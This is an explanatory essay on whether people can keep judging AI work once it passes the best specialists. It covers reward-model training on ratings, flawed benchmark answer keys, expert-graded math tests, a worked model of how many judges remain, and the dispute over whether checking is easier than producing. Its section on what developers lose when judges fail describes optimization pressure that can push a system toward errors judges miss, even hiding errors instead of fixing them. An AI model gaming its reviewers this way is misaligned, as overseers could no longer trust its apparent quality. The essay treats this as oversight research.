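# Who can judge AI work once it reaches the top of a field

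## Who judges AI work, and what makes a judge qualified

A judge of AI work is someone who can say whether an AI system's output is right. Companies need judges to train and test their systems, and the wider world needs them to decide whether to accept a system's results. In the first years of chatbots, nearly any careful reader could be a judge, since the output was mostly summaries, emails and short answers. By late 2025 it included proofs of open mathematical problems, which few people can judge. In October 2025 Ernest Ryu, then a mathematician at the University of California, Los Angeles, used ChatGPT to settle a question about an optimization algorithm that had been open for 42 years. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* quotes his estimate of the audience: "I know 10 people who would very much appreciate a solution."

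Producing is making a piece of work, and checking is deciding whether a finished piece is right. Ryu had tried a few times to produce this proof and failed. ChatGPT also kept returning wrong proofs, but they contained some correct steps, and Ryu could tell which ones they were, so he kept those and fed them back. After about 12 hours of work over three days, he had a proof of a simplified version, and after a few more days he had the full result. Ryu could therefore check somewhat more than he had managed to produce. This gap is the checking margin, or how far above their own producing ability a person can still judge reliably.

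The ceiling effect is the limit that judges' own ability sets on what they can reliably evaluate. Huyen points out in *How to Evaluate AI that's Smarter than Us* that most people can tell when a first-grader's math is wrong, but few can do the same for a doctoral-level argument. Below the ceiling, a verdict depends on the ground truth, the fact that makes a judgment right or wrong. In Ryu's problem, that fact is whether the algorithm converges, which doesn't depend on anyone's opinion. Above the ceiling, the verdict has to depend on something else, perhaps the text's fluency or the writer's reputation. Huyen gives the example of a book summary. Anyone can reject gibberish, but to fault a coherent summary, the judge may have to read the book.

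### How judges set the limit in training, testing and acceptance

The best-documented training example dates from 2022. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, describe how OpenAI turned GPT-3, a model that continued text, into InstructGPT, which followed instructions. About 40 contractors wrote sample responses, then ranked between four and nine model responses to the same prompt. A second model, the reward model, learned to predict those rankings. OpenAI then tuned the language model to write responses that the reward model scored highly. For each pair of responses, training the reward model means making this quantity as small as possible:

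$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x, y_w) - r(x, y_l)\big)$$

In this expression, *x* is the prompt, *y_w* the response that the contractor preferred, *y_l* the other response and *r* the score. The logistic function σ turns a difference in scores into a probability. The expression does not include the ground truth. If 60 percent of contractors prefer a polished wrong proof to a clumsy right one, the best-fitting scores put the wrong proof ahead by log(0.6/0.4), about 0.4, and the last stage of training steers the language model toward proofs like it. Hiring more contractors of the same ability would make the estimate of this gap more precise but would not correct the error.

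In 2022 this probably did little harm. Well over half of the requests asked the model to write, rewrite or brainstorm something, and success at those tasks depends mostly on what readers prefer. The contractors agreed with one another about 73 percent of the time, and the reward model predicted their choices about as often. Training also helped where a reader could check the response against a source. On tasks such as summarizing a supplied text, InstructGPT invented information 21 percent of the time, against 41 percent for GPT-3. The contractors' ability also didn't limit everything the model could do. Instructions about computer code or in other languages were very rare in the training data, but InstructGPT could follow some of them, presumably because GPT-3 had already learned a good deal from the internet. Still, training on rankings cannot reward a distinction that the rankers fail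 to see.

In testing, the judge's work is to prepare the answer key, the answers that the test's writers believe are correct. FrontierMath, run by the research organization Epoch AI, is a set of several hundred mathematics problems. Expert mathematicians wrote and vetted the problems, and a typical one takes a researcher in the relevant branch of mathematics several hours. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* announced in May 2026 that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems, and that Epoch believed most of the flags were correct. The corrected version, which Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* dates to June 12, addressed errors in 42 percent of the problems. A system that finds the right answer loses the point if the key is wrong. If the key were wrong for a third of the problems, a flawless system would score about 67 percent and appear to fail one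 hard problem in three.

For AI work to be accepted, someone qualified to judge it must also be willing to do so. In *Mathematics in the age of AI*, the mathematician Terence Tao (2026) writes that the website collecting Paul Erdős's problems already holds dozens of AI-generated proofs, and that many of them are likely correct. No expert has yet volunteered to verify and vouch for a substantial number of these proofs, and in several cases the people who submitted them have said they are not qualified to do it themselves. Until someone verifies these proofs, other mathematicians have no more reason to build on the correct ones than on the wrong ones.

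### Who has done the judging, 2017 to 2026

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) relied on non-experts to compare pairs of short clips from Atari games and simulated robots and pick the better one. These judges needed no credentials to see which of two robots was walking properly, and about an hour of their time was enough to teach a system complex new behaviors.

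Five years later, raters were judging text instead of clips. OpenAI found its InstructGPT contractors through the freelance site Upwork and the data company Scale AI, and its screening test measured their sensitivity to the preferences of different groups and their ability to identify harmful output. According to *A Survey of Large Language Models* (2023), developers soon expected raters to be educated and to have excellent English, and some chose a group of "super raters" based on performance, for instance how often they agreed. *RLHF Deciphered* (2024) describes a related filter that keeps only raters whose choices agree closely with those of experts. This filter works as long as the developer has experts whose answers it already trusts.

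Then rating itself began to look inadequate. By about 2025, chatbots that had learned from such scores were good at sounding clever but still too unreliable for much real work, as 凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026) recounts. Software was the exception, because a computer can run a program to test whether it works. Financial analyses and advertisements have no such test, so AI companies began paying professionals to write long lists of criteria for good work in their trades. A former journalist recruited by the data company Mercor joined several hundred people writing sample questions, ideal answers and the criteria that made those answers ideal. Each task took several hours. By August 2026, according to The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026), Mercor was paying 30,000 contractors more than $4 million a day, or roughly $130 each. Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) finds recent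 advanced-degree graduates doing this work, alongside underemployed writers and corporate professionals facing layoffs.

Research mathematics calls for a much narrower group. *Beyond Selected Breakthroughs* (2026) lists one test for which 49 mathematicians supplied 100 questions. In *First Proof* (February 2026), Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues posed ten questions from their own research. Only they knew the answers, which they kept encrypted while other people tried the questions with AI systems.

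For a second, more formal batch, described in *First Proof Second Batch*, Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) asked each problem's authors to suggest people qualified to grade it. Confirming three referees per problem, thirty in all, took several rounds of invitations. The referees met at Harvard for two days in June and graded 39 solutions, with at least two referees on each. By comparison, InstructGPT's 40 contractors had ranked responses to some 33,000 prompts.

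Even the specialists' expertise was narrow. Two authors needed several days to solve their own problem in computability theory, and a referee remarked that an expert who knew certain earlier papers could have done it in a few hours. The organizers also wanted the judging to be independent, so referees did not know which system had written which solution, and problem contributors promised to take no work from AI companies from March to September 2026.

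All of this presupposes a human who has already solved the problem, and nobody has solved an open problem. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom built a test from 68 open Erdős problems and marked it with Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check a proof.

### What a judge has to decide

A judge is qualified to assess a piece of work if their verdicts on similar work match the ground truth closely enough for the purpose at hand. People usually rely on degrees, job titles and agreement with colleagues as substitutes for that test. These are weaker evidence near the frontier of a field, where there is little settled work to check anyone's verdicts against. A person can also be qualified to judge one question about a result but not another.

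A judge must first decide whether the work is correct. The referees of First Proof's second batch gave correctness the greatest weight and sorted solutions into four grades, from essentially flawless to rejected. Their working rule was to call a gap minor only if they were so confident a specialist could fix it that nobody would need to review the fix. By that standard, at least one of the four AI systems passed on seven of the ten problems.

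A correct solution may still be poor evidence of what an AI can do. Richard Schwartz of Brown University contributed a problem about Möbius bands, similar to one that had been open for almost 50 years before he published a solution. He wrote beforehand that a correct solution unlike his own would leave him "wildly impressed." Three systems solved the new problem, all by adapting his published proof. Several of the solutions reused his terminology and labels without citing the paper. The proofs were correct, but they were poor evidence that AI could have found the central idea unaided, and recognizing this required knowing Schwartz's paper.

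Even if every announced proof is correct, the announcements reveal little about how often AI succeeds because, as Tao complains, companies announce successes and keep quiet about failures. Adamczewski and Bloom built their test to count failures as well as successes. With a budget of $300 per problem, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved 3 percent of its 68 problems, and the four other systems solved none.

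A judge must also assess whether a result matters. Aleksa Milojević and Benny Sudakov of ETH Zürich described the key observation behind their own First Proof problem as "a nice note" and no fundamental breakthrough. That assessment required knowledge of what their field has and what it lacks, which line-by-line checking does not provide. Ratings of correctness and importance can also point in opposite directions. Torres (2026), in *No. 036*, summarizes a twelve-week study in which AI agents wrote 936 scientific studies. Raters who compared them blind with recent human preprints scored the agents' work higher on rigor and lower on novelty and significance. Importance probably has no ground truth in the sense that correctness does. Tao treats it as something a community works out slowly, as other mathematicians digest a result and build on it.

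### Where AI stands in December 2026

In July 2025 AI models solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for high-school students. On September 8, 2026 OpenAI announced that its models had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI the End of Math As We Know It?* (2026) opens with the computer scientist Scott Aaronson writing that he never again expects to prove a theorem because anyone needs him to. In October OpenAI released more than 700 papers on around 372 problems. The Fields medalist Hugo Duminil-Copin had been working on 16 of those problems for years, according to Jagran Josh's *‘Annihilated My Research Area’* (2026). A proof of the Riemann hypothesis, found with AI, followed in November. Expert-written tests have become too easy for AI at a similar pace. In September GPT-6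 Astra solved the last unsolved problem in FrontierMath's research-level tier, and Epoch AI declared the tier saturated, according to 量子位's *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (2026). In the October round of its benchmark, First Proof (2026) found that the best system answered nine of ten problems correctly and that each problem was solved by at least one system. In software, AI agents often finish tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more.

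In September 2024, Tao compared a new OpenAI model to "a mediocre, but not completely incompetent, graduate student." Huyen recalls people joking afterwards that if evaluating AI already took the brightest human minds, nobody would be qualified to evaluate future models. Research on scalable oversight addresses this problem by looking for methods that let people supervise AI on tasks they cannot evaluate unaided. Some researchers hold that as AI work surpasses that of the best specialists, fewer and fewer people will be able to judge it, until nobody can. Others hold that checking work stays so much easier than producing it that people with suitable tools can go on judging work far beyond anything they could make themselves.

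## The case that qualified judges run out

The argument that judges run out rests on four claims: judging work takes nearly as much skill as producing it, few people in any field have skill near the top, AI output keeps improving, and new experts take years to train, so the supply of judges can't keep pace. If all four hold, the group able to judge the best AI work shrinks to a few specialists and then to nobody, while AI companies keep collecting verdicts from people who can no longer tell whether the work is correct.

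### From Turing to the superalignment team

Most parts of this argument go back to Turing's 1951 lecture *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory*. He imagined a schoolmaster educating a machine by pressing one key for pleasure and another for pain, much the same job OpenAI's contractors later did for InstructGPT. Turing expected machines to overtake human powers before long, and thought there would be plenty to do in trying to "keep one's intelligence up to the standard set by the machines." He did not ask how the schoolmaster would know which key to press once the machine had overtaken him.

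The earliest clear statement of this case is probably Norbert Wiener's *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960). Wiener allowed that people might eventually understand any machine they built, but the machine could finish its task long before they understood it, so human criticism "may be ineffective until long after it is relevant." He pointed to checkers programs that could beat their own programmers after 10 to 20 hours of play and instruction. His worry was mostly about speed, which is a weaker claim than that judges run out, since a slow judge still reaches a verdict. Checkers is also an awkward example, because anyone who knows the rules can see who won.

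AI companies now worry more about whether people are able to judge the work. In July 2023, OpenAI wrote in *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) that "humans won't be able to reliably supervise AI systems much smarter than us." Training on human ratings would then stop working. OpenAI set up a team to solve the problem within four years and promised it a fifth of the computing power the company had secured so far. Five months later, the team's best-known paper, *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023), gave the example of an AI that writes a million lines of very complicated code. People could not reliably tell whether the code did what the user wanted or was safe to run. Leopold Aschenbrenner, who had worked on the team, wrote in *IIIc. Superalignment*, a chapter of Situational Awareness, that people would be "like first graders trying to supervise people with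 multiple doctorates."

These predictions concern systems far beyond human ability, and none comes with a measurement of where human judgment fails. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, by Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute (2026), makes a claim that could apply sooner, to an AI system no cleverer than its judges. It argues that when a task has no clear criteria for success and people's judgment on it is systematically flawed, "human approval does not indicate correctness."

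### How well the four claims hold up

Everyone accepts that judging takes some skill. *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (2026) reports that crowds of non-specialists label images well but cannot reliably say whether health advice is clinically appropriate. This is evidence that doctors judge medical advice better than laypeople do, but the argument needs evidence that a good doctor fails to recognize the work of a better one. Ryu's experience with ChatGPT suggests that a judge can be somewhat less skilled than the work and still judge it adequately. So the claim has to be that a judge's skill must be close to that of the work, and whether qualified judges run out depends heavily on how close.

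The closest published version of the whole argument is *The Benchmark Ceiling* (Esposito and Zhang, 2026), which is about the people who write test questions. Esposito and Zhang hold that the ability to write them is roughly log-normal in any profession, meaning that its logarithm follows a bell curve and very able people form a long, thin tail. A good question writer needs deep knowledge of the subject, judgment that can't be reduced to rules, and an understanding of both how AI systems fail and how to design a test. Few people have all of these. Ten thousand weaker writers don't replace a hundred excellent ones, because most of the weaker writers' questions are so easy that they don't separate the leading systems.

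Esposito and Zhang use pay data on more than 1,000 professionals from micro1, a company that supplies experts to AI developers. These professionals earned more per hour there than in their main jobs. After controlling for field, credentials and experience, the premium was about 28 percentage points higher on the hardest quarter of tasks than on the easiest quarter. This supports the claim that qualified judges are mildly scarce. However, the data come from a company that sells expert labor, and the 28-point difference is smaller than one would expect if only a dozen people could do the hardest tasks.

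As of December 2026, AI output is clearly still improving, and in mathematics it is also arriving faster. Etingof and Gerovitch write in *Mathematics of the Future* (2026) that AI models can now produce a decent and sometimes excellent result within an hour, with little or no human help.

Training an expert is much slower than improving an AI model. Esposito and Zhang point out that expertise takes years of practice, which money alone can't shorten. A student who began a doctorate in autumn 2025, soon after AI models solved five of six olympiad problems, had finished about a year of it when OpenAI announced its Navier–Stokes result.

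### A worked example

Suppose a field has 10,000 people whose skill follows a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve. Measure skill in standard deviations above the average, so that about 1,587 people are above level 1 and about 228 are above level 2. If AI output is at level *z* and the checking margin is *m*, a judge needs a skill of at least *z − m*, and the expected number of judges is

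$$N = 10{,}000 \times \big(1 - \Phi(z - m)\big)$$

where Φ gives the share of people below a level. The table shows *N* under four assumptions about the margin.

| Checking margin | Output at level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed at 1 | 1,587 | 228 | 13.5 | 0.3 |
| Fixed at 2 | 5,000 | 1,587 | 228 | 13.5 |
| Half the level of the output | 1,587 | 668 | 228 | 62 |
| Always 1 less than the level of the output | 1,587 | 1,587 | 1,587 | 1,587 |

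With the margin fixed at 1, the field goes from having plenty of judges at level 2 to probably having none at level 5, where the expected number is 0.3 and the chance that even one exists is about 27 percent. The decline also gets steeper. The expected number of judges falls by a factor of 7 from level 2 to 3, 17 from level 3 to 4, and 43 from level 4 to 5. Recruiting barely helps, because the field would need about 32,000 members to expect a single judge at level 5.

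Doubling the margin postpones the shortage but doesn't prevent it. The second row is the first row moved along by one level, so if AI took a year to climb one level, the larger margin would delay the shortage by a year. The size of a fixed margin only affects when judges run out. If the margin grows half as fast as the output, the number of judges falls more slowly, and 13 or 14 remain at level 6. If it grows as fast as the output, judges never run out. People who think checking is fundamentally easier than producing, an idea computer scientists study as the question of P versus NP, in effect expect something like the bottom row.

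Nobody has measured these quantities. There is no agreed way to place an AI-written proof on a scale of mathematicians' skill, and a bell curve that fits ordinary practitioners may fit the few at the top poorly. With Esposito and Zhang's log-normal curve instead, the same table would apply to the logarithm of skill, and a fixed margin would mean that people can judge work some fixed multiple above their own level.

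### What the worked example leaves out

Skill varies by task. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier*, a July 2026 review, concludes that AI has passed human experts on many bounded, well-specified tasks, while people keep an advantage in long projects, calibration and real novelty. The autumn's mathematical results may already have made some of that list out of date. If AI improves unevenly, qualified judges will run out at different times in different areas, perhaps in one branch of algebra years before a neighboring one. An expert may also be able to judge one feature of a result, such as whether it contradicts a known example, without being able to follow the rest.

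Qualified judges are even scarcer when a result requires two rare skills at once. Suppose a proof at level 3 combines two branches of mathematics, and the margin is 1. Each branch has about 228 people with enough skill. If skill in one branch is unrelated to skill in the other, only about five people have enough in both. Skills within a field are usually somewhat correlated, so the true number would be higher, but still well below 228.

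Dividing the work can undo most of this. Any of the 228 specialists in one branch can check the first half of the proof, and any of the 228 in the other can check the second. Someone still has to check that the halves fit together, for instance that the second half doesn't rely on a slightly stronger theorem than the first half proved. This is usually manageable in a proof, but it is much harder when the parts are uncertain judgments. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of ten safety papers that look like independent evidence but all rest on one assumption. A reviewer who approves each paper can still reach a badly overconfident conclusion.

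The supply of judges may also be less fixed than the argument assumes, because people can catch up. Goedecke (2026), in *AI is breaking our proxies for expertise*, notes that top chess players have learned from computer programs even though many of the programs' moves make little sense to humans. In the worked example, raising everyone's skill by half a standard deviation would increase the number of judges for level 4 output from 13.5 to 62. Bowkis and colleagues also accept that in most fields, later research or real-world results expose mistakes that the first reviewers missed.

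A computer can also put a result beyond doubt when no human can judge it. In 2023, OpenAI's team imagined a million lines of code. According to DeepTech's *青年数学家道心破碎，MIT数学系调研* (2026), the formal proof of the Riemann hypothesis runs to about 17 million lines of Lean, and a computer had checked all of them before mathematicians had worked out how the proof goes. The argument is therefore strongest for work that no computer can check and that a company needs judged now.

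### What a developer loses when judges fail

Training requires immediate verdicts on a system's work. Suppose an AI system makes 100 errors, of which judges notice 80 and miss 20. If training removes nine tenths of the noticed errors, 28 errors remain. The system has improved, but 20 of those 28 errors, or 71 percent, are of the kind that judges miss, up from 20 percent. Bowkis and colleagues call the cause of this shift optimization pressure. It makes human review less informative while the system's approval record improves. The effect could be worse than this arithmetic suggests if it is easier for the system to turn a noticeable error into a hidden one than to fix it.

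Once judges cannot tell correct work from incorrect work at all, the reward depends only on other qualities, such as polish and length. A wrong proof can earn a higher reward for being polished, and Huyen mentions that people tend to prefer longer answers.

There is some experimental evidence that poor judges do less damage than this. Since they could not study people supervising superhuman AI, Burns and colleagues had weak AI models supervise strong ones. They trained a small model on correct labels, let it label new examples, mistakes included, and trained a large model on those labels. For comparison, they trained the same large model on correct labels. They then calculated how much of the possible improvement survived the bad supervision:

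$$\text{performance gap recovered} = \frac{\text{student} - \text{supervisor}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{supervisor}}$$

Here the ceiling is the large model's accuracy after training on correct labels. Suppose the supervisor scores 60 percent and the ceiling is 90. A student that scores 75 has recovered half the gap between them, while one that copies its supervisor has recovered none. On language tasks, GPT-4 typically recovered about half the gap under a supervisor at the level of GPT-2, a much weaker model from 2019. It recovered nearly 80 percent when the training also encouraged it to be confident in its own answers. *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) improved on the original method by skipping labels likely to do harm.

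So a weak judge does not put a hard limit on what a strong system learns. GPT-4 presumably already knew a good deal about the tasks, and the labels only had to elicit that knowledge. But recovery was particularly poor on the task closest to a human judge's work, predicting which responses people prefer in the data used to train ChatGPT's reward model. Burns and colleagues also could calculate the gap only because they had the correct labels. A developer whose judges have failed would not have them, and could not distinguish a student that recovered 80 percent of the gap from one that recovered none.

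Developers also lose the ability to rank their systems. In Esposito and Zhang's model of testing, a system's score equals its true quality plus a bias and some random noise. For systems of the same true quality *q*, scores *s* vary by

$$\mathrm{Var}(s \mid q) = \mathrm{Var}(\xi) + \frac{\sigma^2}{B^2}$$

where ξ is the bias, for instance from test questions that leaked into training data, and σ² sets the amount of noise. *B* is the test's validity, which adds up how well each question separates the leading systems. A question separates them best when its difficulty is close to their level. As AI improves, old questions become too easy and *B* falls, and each halving of *B* quadruples the noise. GLUE, a set of language tasks from 2018, lasted a year by Huyen's account before systems had mastered it. Restoring *B* takes new questions at the level of the best systems. Esposito and Zhang assume,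 plausibly enough, that each increase in difficulty costs more than the last.

Noise in the judges' ratings has the same effect. In *Skill-Augmented AI Agents for Medical Research Analysis* (2026), experts rated AI-written research plans on lung cancer. On average, two experts rating the same plan differed by more than the difference between the two kinds of AI agent the study compared. The paper also lists the rating form, too little training for the raters, and plans of nearly equal quality as possible causes, so the disagreement need not mean that the plans were too advanced for the experts to judge.

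Qualified judges are sometimes unavailable. *EuroExec* (2026), a test of business decisions, used experts to judge AI answers to 413 questions and had expert-written ideal answers for only 33. The paper warns that adding newer AI models will become infeasible without repeating the whole study, because the same experts will no longer be available. The law can also shrink the pool of judges. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting tests of AI in chemistry and biology, offers sample wording for developers who leave out a comparison with human experts. One sample cites US export controls, which could limit who may take part and require six to twelve months for approval in each technical area. Another has the developer state that "human experts no longer provide an informative comparison point." These samples are templates, not findings, but they were evidently included in the expectation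 that some developers would need them.

### Whether fewer people will become experts

The field has kept its 10,000 members so far, but it may shrink. Two days after OpenAI announced its Navier–Stokes result, Ken Ono, a mathematician who had left academia for an AI start-up, told students, postdocs and professors at Berkeley that they might be entering "a profession that might not even exist," according to Quanta Magazine.

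A week later, three mathematicians at MIT began to ask people at that stage of their careers what they planned to do. Brandenberger, Mularczyk and Woodruff (2026), in *Early Career Researcher Responses to AI in Math*, collected 268 responses through an online form that was open from September 17 to October 8. About 85 percent came from graduate students and the rest from postdocs, at nearly 60 institutions, mostly in the United States. Asked whether they had become more or less likely to stay in academic mathematics over the last couple of months, 69.9 percent of the 266 who answered said less likely. DeepTech reports that more than three quarters of respondents felt less motivated to do research, and Radar Digital's *AI makes 70% of young mathematicians rethink career* (2026) reports that 76.3 percent expect more difficulty in getting an academic post.

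These figures cannot be used to predict how many people will leave. Respondents reported only the direction of change in their chance of staying, so someone whose chance fell from 90 to 85 percent counts the same as someone who has all but decided to quit. People shared the form through department mailing lists, group chats and word of mouth, and those upset about AI may have been more likely to fill it in. Nobody knows how many saw it and ignored it. There is also no earlier survey to compare it with, and mathematics was already losing many young researchers to industry. Brandenberger and colleagues acknowledge these limits and call the survey an informal temperature check. However, it may understate current concern, because almost everyone answered before October 6, when OpenAI released its 700 or so papers, and the mood has probably not improved since.

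Leaving a university also doesn't mean losing the ability to judge. *What Happens to Mathematicians When AI Can Do the Math?*, an essay from Washington University in St. Louis, separates the threat to mathematicians' careers from the threat to what they do for everyone else, which includes refusing to accept plausible but unverified claims. AI could eliminate many academic jobs while making that role more important than ever, or it could keep the jobs but leave little of the role.

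Some of the survey's written answers describe how AI can weaken understanding. One respondent sometimes has AI explain the arguments in papers step by step, finds it harder each time to work through an argument alone, and worries about "making me stupider." Another can follow every step of an AI-written proof without gaining the intuition that comes from trying approaches that fail. A third lost several weeks because an AI-generated paper bore directly on their project, but its main theorem was unreadable and none of its human authors could explain it. But several respondents said AI helped them understand papers faster and find errors in their own work.

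In the worked example, a drop in average skill reduces the number of judges more than a loss of people does. With output at level 4 and a margin of 1, the field starts with 13 or 14 judges. Four would remain if seven in ten of the field's members left at random, but only about two would remain if everyone stayed and average skill fell by half a standard deviation. Real departures would not be random, and the strongest young mathematicians may have the best offers elsewhere.

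Outsiders may also find it harder to tell who the remaining judges are. Most people can't assess a mathematician's ideas, as Goedecke observes, but they have heard of Fermat's Last Theorem and can be impressed by whoever proved it. When AI solves the famous problems, a solved problem is no longer good evidence of a person's skill. Etingof and Gerovitch think the profession should respond by giving more weight to understanding and judgment and less to publication records. They want departments to rely more on talks, discussion and oral examinations when they hire, and to train students to check AI output as part of research. Departments that did this might produce more judges than they do now. But oral examinations need examiners who already understand the subject, so the change would be easier to make while the field still has plenty of them.

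## The case that checking stays easier than producing

The opposing view is that people can recognize good work even when it is well beyond what they could produce. Its best-known defenders are Paul Christiano and Jan Leike, two of the researchers who in 2017 had non-experts train simulated robots by comparing pairs of clips. Both have applied the view to alignment research, which studies how to make AI systems do what people intend. They hope AI systems will do much of that research.

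Eliezer Yudkowsky doubts that people could verify alignment research produced by AI. Christiano (2022) replied in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* that in research and development, verification is "much, much easier than generation in virtually every domain." He gave no argument for this there, but that December he offered some everyday examples in the comments on *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General*, a post by the alignment researcher John Wentworth. He said that reviewing a paper takes less work than writing one, that investigators often catch fraud with a tiny fraction of the effort that went into it, and that people can tell that a program is useful without being able to write it.

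Leike made a longer case the same month, while leading alignment research at OpenAI. In *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach*, he observes that sports fans can tell who is playing well, though few could play at that level, and that shoppers can compare smartphones they could never build. Employers spend far less time assessing their staff than the staff spend working. He estimates that a paper for NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, takes more than 1,000 hours to write and about 12 hours to review, yet reviewing committees agree on 77 percent of decisions to accept or reject.

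Some of these examples are weaker than they look. Football fans can rely on a scoreboard, and agreement between committees is only indirect evidence that either is right. Leike also mentions that checking fails in the market for nutritional supplements. They often lack the ingredients on their labels because buyers don't have the laboratory equipment to confirm the contents.

Leike grants that examples from other fields don't prove that checking is easier than producing in alignment research, but he thinks it is. He made this claim in *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks* (2023) and repeated it on the 80,000 Hours podcast and in a 2024 talk, *Scaling Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. His main argument is that if alignment research were as hard to evaluate as to produce, a person who solved the problem could not convince anyone else, and every AI developer would have to find the solution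 independently. The same argument appears in the discussion of his earlier post, *A minimal viable product for alignment*. Wei Dai, known for his work in cryptography, replied there that the opposite problem is more likely, because people are too easily convinced by informal arguments with hidden flaws. Leike's argument doesn't rule this out. If good ideas spread, researchers must be able to recognize some of them, but they may still be unable to reject persuasive bad ones.

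Leike's plan needs human judges to keep up only for a limited time. He wants people to supervise an AI system about as good as they are at alignment research, or slightly better, and then have that system help align its successors. A fixed checking margin only delays the shortage of judges in the worked example, but a delay might be enough for this plan. In *Alignment is not solved*, written in January after he had moved to Anthropic, Leike (2026) says people can still read and understand what AI models produce. He expects many current methods to work differently once people can't. He also reports little progress on hard tasks without clear right answers, although his team devoted much of its oversight research to them in 2025. *Can we safely automate alignment research* (Carlsmith, 2025) argues that some types of alignment research are easier to evaluate than others.

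### Why AI improves fastest where checking is easy

In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* (July 2025), Jason Wei compared how hard tasks are to do with how hard they are to check. A sudoku takes much longer to solve than to check. Adding two 900-digit numbers takes about as long to check as to do. Some tasks are much harder to check than to do. Anyone can propose a diet of only bison and broccoli, but finding out whether it benefits people would take years.

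Wei's "verifier's law" is that the ease of training AI on a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is. He considers a task highly verifiable if everyone agrees on what a good solution is, a check takes seconds, many checks can run at once, the result closely tracks quality, and the check can rank solutions instead of only passing or failing them. Verifiability matters because, in reinforcement learning, a system attempts a task many times and training strengthens whatever earned a high score. Fast checks allow more attempts, and accurate checks make each attempt more informative. Willison (2025) quotes the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy making much the same point, that what matters is how far an AI can "practice" a task.

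AI's progress since then mostly fits Wei's law. AI has improved dramatically in mathematics and software, where computers can check much of the work. But easy checking isn't enough. GPT-6 Astra solved very few of the open Erdős problems in Adamczewski and Bloom's test, even though Lean can check a proof of such a problem. These problems lack the last of Wei's properties, since a proof either passes or fails. His law is also hard to refute because it covers only tasks that are "possible to solve."

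If Wei is right, AI will get furthest ahead of people on tasks that can be checked automatically, where human judges matter least. The shortage of judges would then do less damage than the worked example suggests. Judges would still be needed for work that can't be checked automatically, where a system trained mostly on checkable tasks might nonetheless write very convincingly.

People can also make a task easier to check by preparing in advance. Wei's examples are an answer key for a mathematics contest and a set of tests for a computer program. These make every later check easy, but preparing them takes skill. *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026), a study of language models that write lists of acceptable answers and leave some out, points out that writing such a list is itself a form of producing.

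Some evidence suggests that checking gets relatively easier as tasks get harder, as the bottom row of the worked example requires. *Pushing Test-Time Scaling Limits of Deep Search with Asymmetric Verification* (2025) counted the tool calls, such as web searches, that AI models used to find an answer and to check a proposed one. Checking took fewer calls on most of the research tasks tested, and the gap grew with difficulty. However, tool calls measure effort, while the worked example is about skill. Questions of this kind also tend to have short answers that a few searches can confirm, unlike a long argument in which every step matters.

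### P and NP

*The Future of Facts* (2026) distinguishes two reasons why checking can be easier than producing. One is memory, since picking a name from a list is easier than recalling it. This helps judges only with things they have seen before, so it is of little use for new results. The other is computational, which is why Leike and others cite P and NP.

P is the class of yes-or-no questions that a computer can answer quickly. NP is the class of yes-or-no questions for which a computer can quickly confirm a "yes" if someone supplies the right evidence, called a witness. "Quickly" means the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the question, such as its square or cube.

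Take the question of whether 8051 has any factors besides 1 and itself. One way to find out is to divide it by each prime in turn: 2, 3, 5, 7 and so on. The first prime that divides it exactly is 83, the 23rd on the list, so the search takes 23 divisions. Someone who is handed the witness, 83 and 97, needs one multiplication:

$$83 \times 97 = 8051$$

The gap widens quickly as numbers get longer. If a 100-digit number is the product of two 50-digit primes, this search takes more than 10⁴⁶ divisions. Checking the factors by the method taught in school takes about 2,500 single-digit multiplications, plus some adding. There are better ways to search, and how hard it is to produce an answer depends on which ones people know. Someone who notices that 8051 is 90² − 7² can write it as (90 − 7) × (90 + 7) and skip all 23 divisions.

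A lecture at the University at Buffalo introduces NP with a similar example from logic. The problem is to decide whether a formula built from statements that can each be true or false has some combination that makes the whole formula true. Checking one combination is quick, but finding one that works by trial can take up to 2ⁿ attempts for *n* statements, or about a billion for 30.

Every question in P is also in NP, because a checker can ignore the witness and work out the answer alone. In this limited sense, checking is never harder than solving. Leike noted in 2022 that most computer scientists believe P and NP are different. If they are, there are questions whose answers a computer can check quickly but cannot find quickly.

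### Wentworth's objection

Wentworth accepts all of this but denies that it supports the general principle. NP is by definition the class of problems whose solutions are easy to check. If P and NP differ, checking is easier than producing among problems where checking is easy, which he calls "rather a less impressive claim." It doesn't cover problems outside NP, and alignment research might be one of them.

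His counterexample concerns programs that halt, or eventually stop running. Producing one is easy, since a program that prints "hello" and stops will do. But no method can decide, for every possible program, whether it halts. Suppose a program H could. Someone could then write a program D that runs H on D itself and does the opposite of H's output, running forever if the output is "halts" and stopping if it is "doesn't halt". H would be wrong about D, so H cannot exist.

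Several people replied that this compares different jobs. The producer has to write one program of their choice, while the checker has to deal with every program anyone could write. If the producer had to list every program that halts, producing would be impossible too.

The comparison may still be the right one for AI, since the AI system chooses what to submit and the judge has to assess whatever it chooses. A commenter's example also turns the factoring problem around in this way. Anyone can pick the primes 83 and 97 and multiply them, but someone who is given only the result, 8051, may need all 23 divisions to tell whether it is the product of exactly two primes. If the person who chose the primes reveals them, the recipient needs only one multiplication to check the product and eight small divisions to confirm that both numbers are prime. So how hard a result is to check depends partly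 on whether its producer shows the working.

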